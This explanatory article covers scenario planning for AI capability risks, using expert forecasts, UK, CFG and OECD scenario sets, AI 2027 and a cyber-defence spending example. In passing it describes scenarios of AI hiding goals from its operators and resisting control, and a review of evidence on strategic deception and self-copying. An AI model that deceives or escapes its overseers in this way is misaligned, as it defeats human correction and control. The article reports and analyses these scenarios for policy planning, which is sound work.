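# Scenario planning for AI capability risks under deep uncertainty

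## Why is planning for AI capabilities a problem of deep uncertainty?

Scenario planning for AI capability risks is a way of preparing for harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems when nobody can assign agreed probabilities to their future abilities. Planners describe a few plausible futures, usually three to eight, and test a policy against each one. An AI capability risk is the risk of harm from a new ability of an AI system, whether people misuse the ability or the system acts against its operators' intent. Governments, AI laboratories and research institutes face such risks, and the UK government has published AI scenarios for its own planners. Military analysts and oil companies had already developed these methods for other problems.

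### A spending decision

Suppose a US official must decide how much to spend on defences against AI-enabled cyberattack over the next five years. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents forecasts from the ninth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. If AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans, the median expert expects $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

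A hypothetical programme available to the official costs $6 billion a year. Its net benefit in 2031 depends on that year's losses and the share of them that the programme prevents.

| Share of losses prevented | Losses of $46bn | Losses of $70bn | Losses of $93bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$3.7bn | −$2.5bn | −$1.4bn |
| 10% | −$1.4bn | +$1.0bn | +$3.3bn |
| 15% | +$0.9bn | +$4.5bn | +$8.0bn |

In the middle row, the programme breaks even at losses of $60 billion. If the official treats the two medians as the only possible outcomes and *p* is the probability of rapid progress, the expected loss is 46 + 24*p* billion dollars, which exceeds $60 billion when *p* is above about 58%. An official who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance should therefore reject the programme, while a colleague who thinks the chance is 65% should buy it. In the top and bottom rows, *p* doesn't affect the decision,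 because whether the programme pays for itself is the same across the whole row.

The official needs to know the probability of rapid progress and the share of losses prevented, but has neither number. Experts disagree about the first. The second depends on whether new AI abilities help attackers more than defenders. Forecasters who predicted high losses in the LEAP survey argued that they do, because old computer systems and human habits stay vulnerable. Reported crime losses are also a narrow measure. Espionage and attacks on power or water systems would need their own figures, and someone would have to decide how to weigh a day without water against a stolen bank balance.

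### Risk, deep uncertainty and scenarios

Analysts usually describe a risk by the probability of a harm and its severity. An insurer with data on thousands of burglaries can estimate both. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) uses a broader definition from the management literature, which covers any possibility that events and their impacts "may turn out differently than anticipated". This definition is easier to apply to a new technology because it doesn't require probabilities, but without them it is harder to budget for the risk.

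Uncertainty is any gap in knowledge about what will happen. It can be mild, as when an insurer does not know which houses burglars will enter next year but has a good idea how many. Uncertainty is deep when the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how probable the key inputs are. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from RAND, the US research organisation where much of this work began, adds disagreement over how to value the outcomes. Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Deep) Uncertainty* includes disputes about where the system's boundaries lie. These are unsettled in the cyber case, where an official may or may not count attacks on allies. More data does not always help. Kwakkel's *Managing deep uncertainty* attributes deep uncertainty partly to intrinsic limits on predicting complex systems and partly to stakeholders who see different problems in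 the same facts.

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, which planners use to test plans rather than to predict. A forecast states what will probably happen, or how probable it is, and can be scored against later events. "Reported losses will reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid" is a conditional forecast. A scenario would describe how criminals came to automate fraud, how banks responded and where the response fell short, and it could be useful even if its author thought it unlikely. Security specialists also write threat models, which set out who might attack, how, and against which target, often without explaining how the wider world reached that point. A worst case is the most damaging outcome planners are willing to consider, and a plan built for it alone may waste money if any other outcome occurs.

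Writers on AI do not always separate forecasts from scenarios. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), the best-known AI scenario, narrates the arrival of superhuman AI and states that its goal is "predictive accuracy". Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, with median dates somewhat later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a review for RAND, advises planners to treat forecasts as if they were scenarios. It notes that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first settling how likely it is.

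That habit goes back to Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked at RAND from 1947 to 1961 and used scenarios in *On Thermonuclear War* to think through how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. As Farber and Lakhtakia recount, his method addressed a weakness in the systems analysis then in use, which weighed objectives and assigned probabilities to find the option with the best expected outcome. Kahn understood the mathematics and its limits, and insisted that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device". The oil company Shell had a forecasting system, the Unified Planning Machinery, which made six-year forecasts that assumed existing trends would continue. In the mid-1960s, a separate exercise looking ahead to the year 2000 led the company to doubt that the oil market would stay predictable. Pierre Wack and other Shell planners then developed scenarios in the 1970s to change how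 managers thought the market worked. Peter Schwartz, who had also planned for Shell, later described the steps for general readers.

### Predict-then-act and monitor-and-adapt

In *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, Lempert and Miro describe an approach they call "predict-then-act", in which a planner predicts future conditions and then chooses the plan that best fits the prediction. An official who multiplies losses by probabilities and picks the option with the best expected result is following this approach. Lempert and Miro grant that it works well when uncertainties are small. Under deep uncertainty it can break down, because planners who have settled on one prediction may stop looking at the conditions under which it would fail. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, also argues that advice in the form of predictions can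 undermine trust, because people who dislike a policy have every reason to attack the forecast behind it.

The usual alternative is to "monitor and adapt", a phrase from Adamczak's (2023) notes on a standard text in the field, *Book: Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*. The planner takes a first step that looks sensible across many futures, then watches what happens and changes the plan accordingly. For cyber defence, the first step might be a smaller programme that the government could expand quickly. Robust decision making, one method of this kind, tests a plan against a very large number of futures to find where it fails.

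An official who waits for clearer evidence loses time to prepare, and the LEAP figures give some idea of how much. The experts' slow and rapid paths differ by $6 billion in 2026, $15 billion in 2028 and $24 billion in 2031. Early on, the gap is small enough that ordinary fluctuations in reported crime could hide it. By the time it is clear, the official has lost several years in which to train staff and replace old systems. Sarma and colleagues argue that if AI advances fast enough, there may be little time to adjust policy to evidence, and that planners should then prepare across scenarios in advance and rely less on step-by-step adaptation. Monitor-and-adapt therefore still depends on a prediction that the warning will come early enough to use.

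### How far the experts disagree

Whether AI fits the definition of deep uncertainty is partly an empirical question, and the longest record is of timelines, or estimates of when AI will reach some very high level of ability. Surveys of AI researchers have asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for a 50% chance of it moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The estimate for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Estimates for smaller milestones moved too. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. In 2023, when AI could perhaps already do it, they said 2025.

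These medians hide wide disagreement among experts. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the individual answers from 2023 and combined the questions about tasks with those about occupations. The middle half of experts gave full automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%. The wording of the question mattered almost as much as who answered it. When the survey asked for the number of years until high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance, the median answer was 20. When it gave other respondents a date and asked for a probability, the median did not reach 50% until the date was 40 years away. A planner who wants "the experts' probability" therefore has to choose a question format first.

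The present spread of forecasts is wider in some respects. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is at the early end, and its estimates have swung within a single year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident". In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

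Lifland and colleagues based their new forecast mainly on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They estimated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the new forecast could become outdated as quickly as the last one.

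The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a far more sceptical estimate from the LEAP survey of April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chances are therefore roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave the same 80% chance and a conditional median date of 2047.

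The two groups answered slightly different questions. LEAP asked when a majority of panellists would agree that its bar had been met, which could be well after the fact, and its survey closed six months before the METR estimate. But the AI Futures Project's bar is in one respect higher, since AI must beat the top experts and not just a strong professional. The AI Futures Project still gives near-even odds of AI clearing that bar before 2028, while LEAP's panel gives a one-in-five chance for LEAP's version by 2039. Past accuracy is not yet a basis for choosing between them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better on questions about 2025, but the difference was not statistically significant.

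Experts also disagree about how the system works, which is the other half of the definition. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Two people could therefore agree on the date of AGI and still plan for different economic effects. One might point to electricity, which took two to four decades to raise productivity across US manufacturing, and the other to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. Sarma and colleagues cite both cases and observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts.

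LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025, its expert panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. This does not prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but it does show the risk of treating a 10% chance as zero when planning.

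### What planners can forecast

Sarma and colleagues argue, however, that some inputs to AI development help predict its course. The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between computing power, data and a model's error rate, have held over several orders of magnitude. In 2025, large technology companies were planning to spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which is a kind of forecast because they stand to lose money if they are wrong. Short-range predictions of test scores have also done well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecaster was about right on AI benchmarks in 2025 but too low on company revenue growth.

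On this view, the uncertainty is only partly deep, and planners who declare everything unknowable discard information. That seems correct, but the predictable part shrinks quickly as forecasts extend further ahead or move beyond hardware. If computing power grows fourfold a year, it multiplies by 64 in three years and by about 1,000 in five. If it grows sixfold a year, the figures are 216 and about 7,800. A trend that looks steady on a chart therefore leaves nearly an eightfold range by 2031, and what the extra computing power can do is a further uncertainty. Investment is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the companies that spend the most often also make the boldest claims, and some may spend mainly for fear of falling behind a rival.

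Even short-range forecasts of AI capability can quickly become outdated. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, experts predicted the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened less than three weeks earlier.

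Wack's term "pre-determined" helps separate what can be forecast from what can't. It describes an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges means high water at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days after that. Pre-determined elements appear in every scenario. For the cyber-defence plan, they probably include some growth in computing power over the next two or three years, given the money already committed. They don't include whether the resulting systems will help attackers more than defenders, and in the official's table the outcome depends more on that than on the pace of progress.

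## How do experts cut many possible AI futures down to a few scenarios?

The cyber-defence official could list the main uncertainties in an afternoon, including the pace of AI progress, whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, who controls the best systems and how far governments cooperate. Ten uncertainties with two possible outcomes each make 1,024 possible futures, too many to discuss one by one. Planners therefore narrow them down to a few, called a scenario set.

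*Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026), a study of how software development may change, takes five criteria for a useful scenario from the planning literature. The scenario should be possible, contain no contradictions, help with a decision, challenge conventional wisdom and differ in kind from present practice. The scenarios in a set should also differ from one another, because testing a plan against two similar scenarios reveals little more than testing it against one.

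These criteria conflict. Experts judge plausibility partly by conventional wisdom, so many will find a future that challenges it less plausible. To make scenarios more different, planners give the factors more extreme values, which are harder to combine without contradiction. Choosing scenarios for relevance favours those in which things go wrong. An official who plans for cyberattacks has little interest in a scenario where they fade away, but without one, the official can't see when money spent preparing for attacks would be wasted.

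### Two axes

The simplest method is a grid. Planners list the factors that could shape the outcome and rate each for importance and uncertainty. Factors that score high on both are called critical uncertainties. Planners pick two of these, give each two contrasting values, and write a story for each of the four resulting cells. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) describes a grid that crosses AI advancement with workforce readiness. In its Supercharged Progress scenario, both are high.

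The official could use the pace of AI progress as one axis and the share of losses that the programme prevents, set at 5% or 15%, as the other. The earlier table showed that the programme loses money at 5% and pays for itself at 15%, whatever the pace of progress. Four cells are therefore enough to show that the decision to buy depends on the share of losses prevented.

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), arranges a larger set of scenarios along two axes. One is whether AI-automated research brings fast progress or progress stays gradual. The other is whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI development (centralised) or several compete (decentralised). The five core scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

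With five scenarios and only four cells, at least two scenarios must share a cell, so something besides the axes must distinguish them. Diplomacy and Arms Race follow similar paths until 2027, and CFG assumes that the computing power of the largest training run initially grows 3.25-fold a year in both. After that, they differ in what governments do. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident slows development, while in Arms Race the United States and China compete through state-backed projects.

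The two endings of Plateau diverge even more. By early 2027, progress is slow and many developers are active. A fictional company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In "A bright winter", the run disappoints, investors leave, and cheap AI tools become part of everyday life. Cybercrime has risen, but large firms and essential services have strong AI-assisted defences. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a similarly capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. A research group removes its safeguards, and ransomware overwhelms small companies and town governments. The official might want very different budgets for these two worlds, although both come from the same cell of the grid.

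### Striking out combinations

CFG built its set of scenarios using morphological analysis, in which planners list every combination of the values of several factors and remove those that cannot occur together. The two axes mainly help readers navigate the scenarios and were not used to build the set. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) had used the same method in 2023, and its process is easier to follow because it began with fewer factors.

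GO-Science quickly wrote its first set of scenarios for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023, and published them as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The analysts chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. For each one they defined two plausible extremes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. They tested each outcome against every other and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

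Testing pairs of outcomes saves a great deal of work because rejecting one pair removes every future that contains it. Five factors with two values each make 32 futures and 40 pairs of values from different factors. Rejecting one pair, such as high capability with low use, removes eight futures. Rejecting a second pair, from two other factors, leaves only 18. The saving grows with the number of factors. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses 14 factors with three or four values each, which make 15,116,544 combinations but only about 1,000 pairs. However, one mistaken judgement about a pair can remove more than a million futures that nobody has examined.

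CFG started with 25 factors and cut them to nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, so there were 512 combinations. CFG published four rules for striking some of them out:

- An escalating US–China AI rivalry cannot occur without automated AI research, because governments would not otherwise give AI such priority.
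- Failure to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems share their developers' goals, drops out where AI research is not automated, because weaker systems make it less pressing.
- Powerful open-weight models appear only with large-scale misuse.
- One developer cannot be at least a year ahead of all others while the US lead over China is less than a year, unless an international agreement is in force.

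These consistency rules alone leave 210 of the 512 combinations. CFG then grouped those 210 into about ten narratives by discussing which differences mattered to policymakers. Judgement about relevance therefore shortened the list much more than the rules did.

Only the last rule is a matter of logic, and it misses a case. Its two conditions conflict if an American company leads everyone by a year, because that company then also leads China by a year. But both conditions hold if a Chinese company is well ahead, because the best American developer's lead over China is then less than a year. The rule therefore removes every future in which a Chinese developer has a clear lead and no treaty exists. A defence planner would probably want to keep at least one of those.

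The open-weight rule has a larger effect on policy. CFG left out a future with powerful but harmless open models because misuse seemed more relevant to policymakers and the set had to stay manageable, not because it considered that future improbable. If a ministry used the set to test a ban on powerful open models, the ban would look good before anyone had studied it, because these models do great damage in every scenario where they appear. "A bright winter" does include harmless open models, but they are mostly older or smaller ones.

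### The UK scenarios of June 2026

GO-Science updated its set of critical uncertainties in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), working with the UK's AI Security Institute and technology ministry. It kept most of the earlier themes but separated AI's effect on jobs from how much people use it, which raised the number of uncertainties to six. Two extremes for each would give 64 combinations, and the five-point scale GO-Science used allows 15,625. A score of 1 marks the lowest plausible outcome for 2030, which for capability still means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

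| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough. GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 3 for distribution in the scenario itself and a 2 in an annex.

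In the Slow Burn scenario, AI progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code but still struggles with open-ended work, and organisations limit what it may do without supervision. Cyber defences generally keep pace with attacks. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but open-weight systems have nearly caught up with the best closed ones. Many countries and companies benefit, as do criminals. Attackers generally outpace defenders, and AI systems that their operators no longer control cause service outages.

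In both middle scenarios, AI can do most of a remote employee's work. In Augmented Growth, earlier accidents have led allied countries to agree on safety standards. People still supervise most tasks, and the economy booms while unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two US companies hold nearly the whole market, and firms replace staff instead of expanding output. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit leaves the UK.

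The Take-Off scenario begins in 2029, when AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States and China are in an arms race, and developers neglect safety. During training, the leading system acquired goals that it hides from its operators. It also resists control and runs critical systems.

The pairs are useful for testing a plan. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, so officials can compare them to see what happens when attackers gain an advantage over defenders while the general level of AI stays the same, which is the comparison the cyber programme needs. Take-Off is not in a pair, because it is the only scenario with a capability score above 3. Its security score is 1, so the 2026 set contains no future in which AI is both extremely capable and secure.

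### A consistency check by hand

Such a future might be missing because it contradicts itself. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes cross-impact balance, a formal method for checking this. Experts score how strongly each outcome encourages or discourages the others, and analysts look for combinations of outcomes that support one another. People struggle to do this reliably in their heads when a system has many parts, but three factors are manageable.

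GO-Science expects its critical uncertainties to affect each other in three ways. Higher capability tends to lower security, because safety measures lag behind. It also tends to lower cooperation by encouraging arms races. Security and cooperation tend to rise together, since no country can make a global technology safe alone. The table applies these tendencies to the four futures with high capability.

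| Security | Cooperation | Capability and security | Capability and cooperation | Security and cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Strained | Strained | Fits |
| High | Low | Strained | Fits | Strained |
| Low | High | Fits | Strained | Strained |
| Low | Low | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Only the last row, Take-Off, fits all three tendencies. A planner who rejected every strained pair would keep that future and lose the other three. But the same rule would remove Open Frontier, a scenario GO-Science kept, where capability, security and cooperation are all low. GO-Science itself notes that higher capability "could also mobilise cooperation", and in Augmented Growth dangerous incidents do lead to agreement. By GO-Science's reasoning, the strained rows are therefore less likely but not contradictory.

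The 2023 set supports this reading. It included "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", which GO-Science scored 5 for capability, 4 for safety and 2 for cooperation. That combination is the second row of the table, and it passed the consistency check at the time. In 2026, GO-Science merged the scenario with "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which had a safety score of 1, and gave the merged scenario a 1 for safety too. GO-Science explained that both earlier stories had covered misaligned AI and that the lower score reflected their themes better. The change is reasonable for that one story, but it left no scenario in the set with the earlier combination.

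A department that tests a plan against Take-Off can't tell whether the plan fails because AI is extremely capable or because it is out of control. If superhuman systems obeyed their owners, governments would still have to decide who may own them, how to tax the profits and what to do about unemployment. Cyber defence could also look quite different, because a trustworthy system of that ability might repair software faster than criminals could attack it. The official would have to write this scenario separately, perhaps by keeping Take-Off's capability score and changing its security score to 4.

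GO-Science encourages departments to adapt the set. The Department of Health and Social Care did so by treating advanced AI as a baseline assumption and using only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This gave it longer, more detailed scenarios for hospitals and care homes, but removed both futures in which progress slows. The department therefore cannot use the remaining three to test a health plan that depends on AI arriving on time against a serious delay.

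### One axis

A set of scenarios can also vary a single factor. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) arranged four scenarios by whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD had already developed a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level, for nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. Those scores stay the same if progress stalls, but if it accelerates, systems reach 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the two that concern robots.

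With one axis, the scenarios have a clear order, and the actual pace of progress will fall between two of them or near one. Experts can also give separate evidence for each scenario. Hobbs and colleagues compare a stall with the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. They compare acceleration with the cost of DNA sequencing, which new techniques repeatedly cut. They also list reasons to doubt each scenario. For example, a complete stall would be surprising because some algorithmic advances are likely by 2030.

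Their figures are specific enough for later events to contradict. In the lowest scenario, where progress stalls, AI in mid-2030 would complete software tasks that take a human expert four hours, with a 50% success rate. The analysis used information up to October 2025. By February 2026, when the OECD published the paper, METR's estimate of the task length at that success rate had reached 12 hours, according to GO-Science. The lowest scenario was therefore already too low for software, though other abilities could still stall.

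The drawback of this clarity is that the scenarios differ only in capability. They do not distinguish a world where one company owns the best system from one where everyone has it, or a world where defenders win from one where attackers do. Hobbs and colleagues discuss regulation, investment and public opinion mainly as things that could speed up or slow down progress. To add some variety, they give each scenario two variants, in which particular abilities run ahead or fall behind. In one variant of the stall, for example, AI gets better at supervising its own work and can do simple computer tasks unaided. But all eight variants concern what AI can do, so the cyber official would learn something about the columns of the original table but almost nothing about its rows.

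### One story

*AI 2027* goes to the opposite extreme, following one main line of events in great detail. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, also from the AI Futures Project, proposes a way to use such a story for planning. Someone proposing a policy writes a plausible course of events in which the policy makes the world better, and keeps asking what happens next and whether everyone is acting on their incentives. If they cannot write the story, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

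A law that makes AI companies liable for harm could help in some scenarios and do little in others. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold. OpenBrain doesn't know whether Agent-4 shares its goals, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of Agent-4, and if it stops, it may lose its lead. The threat of lawsuits might have prevented some risky product launches earlier in the story, but it does little to change OpenBrain's choice about whether to continue. Someone who fears this future therefore needs a different policy, while someone who mainly fears misuse by criminals could still favour liability.

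A story of this kind shows the order in which things must happen, which a table of scores cannot. When the AI Futures Project drafted a later scenario, it planned to have the United States and China agree to pause development, but then noticed that neither country could verify the other's compliance because much of the necessary technology did not exist. It went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology. A planner who had only set global cooperation to 5 might have missed the problem.

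The method's weakness is that any detailed story is unlikely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Readers tend to forget this because people judge events to be more likely when they can easily picture them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writers can become too attached to one scenario, and recommends policies that would also work in many others. It distinguishes its method, which tests one plan in depth, from scenario planning, which explores a range of contingencies. The two methods work well in sequence, since an official could use a set of scenarios to find the future in which the cyber programme does worst, then trace that future year by year to see why.

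Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI futures, argues for the broader exercise partly because AI forecasting has a poor record. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasting site Metaculus barely beat chance. In a later contest on existential risk, superforecasters and specialists debated for months without converging on the danger from AI. The group still sees a use for forecasts. A strategy usually works in some scenarios and fails in others, and once planners know which, they know which probability they need. In the cyber case, they need the probability of rapid progress only if the programme would prevent about 10% of losses.

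Convergence Analysis also explains why planners should examine factors together. Most people who worry about AI would prefer human-level systems to arrive in 20 years rather than five, and safety to be easy rather than hard. But if safety is easy, an earlier arrival might be better, because the benefits would come sooner. Planners who consider arrival dates alone would miss this. Convergence Analysis says people can reason through combinations of at most four to six factors without special methods. Hua and Belfield had 486 combinations in their study of how well EU competition law would hold up as AI develops, and they examined most of their factors one at a time.

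### What "plausible" means, and who decides

None of these sets includes probabilities. GO-Science places them outside its scope, CFG considered including them but decided against it, and Hobbs and colleagues think the uncertainty is too great. All of them call their scenarios plausible, but they use the word differently. Hobbs and colleagues consider a scenario plausible if the evidence is insufficient to dismiss it, a low standard that both a stall and superintelligence meet. GO-Science relies more on whether experts find a story coherent and well supported by research.

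Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, give "plausible" a stricter meaning. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. For each study, they asked whether it measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that loss of control is unlikely. Researchers may never be able to responsibly run tests realistic enough to justify a higher rating for the most dangerous abilities.

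Readers can inspect this definition, but it is a poor filter for choosing scenarios. Evidence about new abilities arrives late, and Uuk and colleagues covered only systems available up to mid-2025. A planner who accepted only well-evidenced futures would exclude Take-Off until shortly before it happened, if not later. The looser definitions avoid that mistake, but excluding a combination as implausible means judging its probability to be below some threshold, and none of the three scenario sets specifies one. A workshop might dismiss a catastrophe with a 2% chance as far-fetched, even though preparing for it might be worth billions of dollars.

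Readers can also assign probabilities to scenarios without noticing. Someone who gives the UK's five scenarios equal weight has assigned 40% to slow progress, 40% to continued progress and 20% to Take-Off by 2030. The AI Futures Project's forecasts imply a much higher figure for Take-Off, and the median expert's forecasts in the LEAP survey imply a much lower one. A busy official could easily conclude that GO-Science holds a view between these two, but GO-Science did not choose one fast scenario out of five to express such a view.

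The choice of experts matters because a vote on individual scenarios can produce a lopsided set if most voters share a concern. Planners can check for this by measuring how different the winning scenarios are. GO-Science consulted more than 70 people for its 2023 set, and the vote favoured diverse and informative scenarios, so a popular scenario was not necessarily a likely one. Even so, no scenario in the set scored above 3 for cooperation. GO-Science had deliberately excluded largely favourable futures because most of its experts thought good outcomes would require government action, which the scenarios were meant to leave out. In 2026, it added the Augmented Growth scenario to provide more balance. Members of the public commented on the 2023 scenarios after they were written and put safety above capability, but they did not choose which futures to include.

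CFG consulted 20 experts and excluded people with direct ties to industry, to keep commercial interests out. GO-Science took advice from staff at Google DeepMind and IBM, who know more about what companies are building but also have more at stake in government policy. Otherwise, the groups of advisers overlap. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, contributed to CFG's scenarios and advised on or reviewed GO-Science's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge is also listed as an adviser to both, and CFG's experts included two members of the AI Futures Project. Because of this overlap, when these scenario sets agree that AI could automate its own development or that an arms race would weaken safety, planners should not count the agreement as several independent opinions.

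## How does integrated risk assessment put numbers on AI scenarios?

From the UK scenarios, the cyber-defence official could learn that a programme fails in Open Frontier, but not whether that danger justifies spending $6 billion a year. In integrated risk assessment, analysts try to quantify the danger by tracing each path from a hazard, the source of the danger, to the harm it could cause, and estimating the path's likelihood and severity within one model.

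Analysts usually start from a definition that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981, which describes a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). Keeping the three parts separate lets an analyst distinguish between risks with the same expected loss. A 50% chance of losing $2 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $1 million, but few companies would prepare for them in the same way.

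In integrated risk assessment, a scenario is much narrower than one of GO-Science's. It describes a single route to harm, such as a criminal gang breaking into a small company's network and demanding a ransom, and many such scenarios can happen in the same year. Touzet and colleagues argue that people need estimates as well as scenarios to weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it, and that estimates alone give an incomplete picture of the risk.

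### Trees and networks

Engineers draw these routes in several ways. One is a fault tree, which starts with the harm and works backwards. If attackers have cut off a town's water, they must have entered the control system and then overridden its safety limits. Both steps are necessary, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The attackers could enter with either a stolen password or through unpatched software. If the two attempts are independent and have success rates of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

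An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as an employee opening a malicious attachment. It branches at each defence, depending on whether the defence works, and each path ends in an outcome with its own probability.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an event or quantity and each arrow shows that one affects another. Analysts give every node a set of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. The network can represent a cause that affects many steps, such as an attacker's skill. Analysts can also enter new evidence at one node and recalculate the rest.

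### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, combined these tools into a six-step method in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to cyberattacks.

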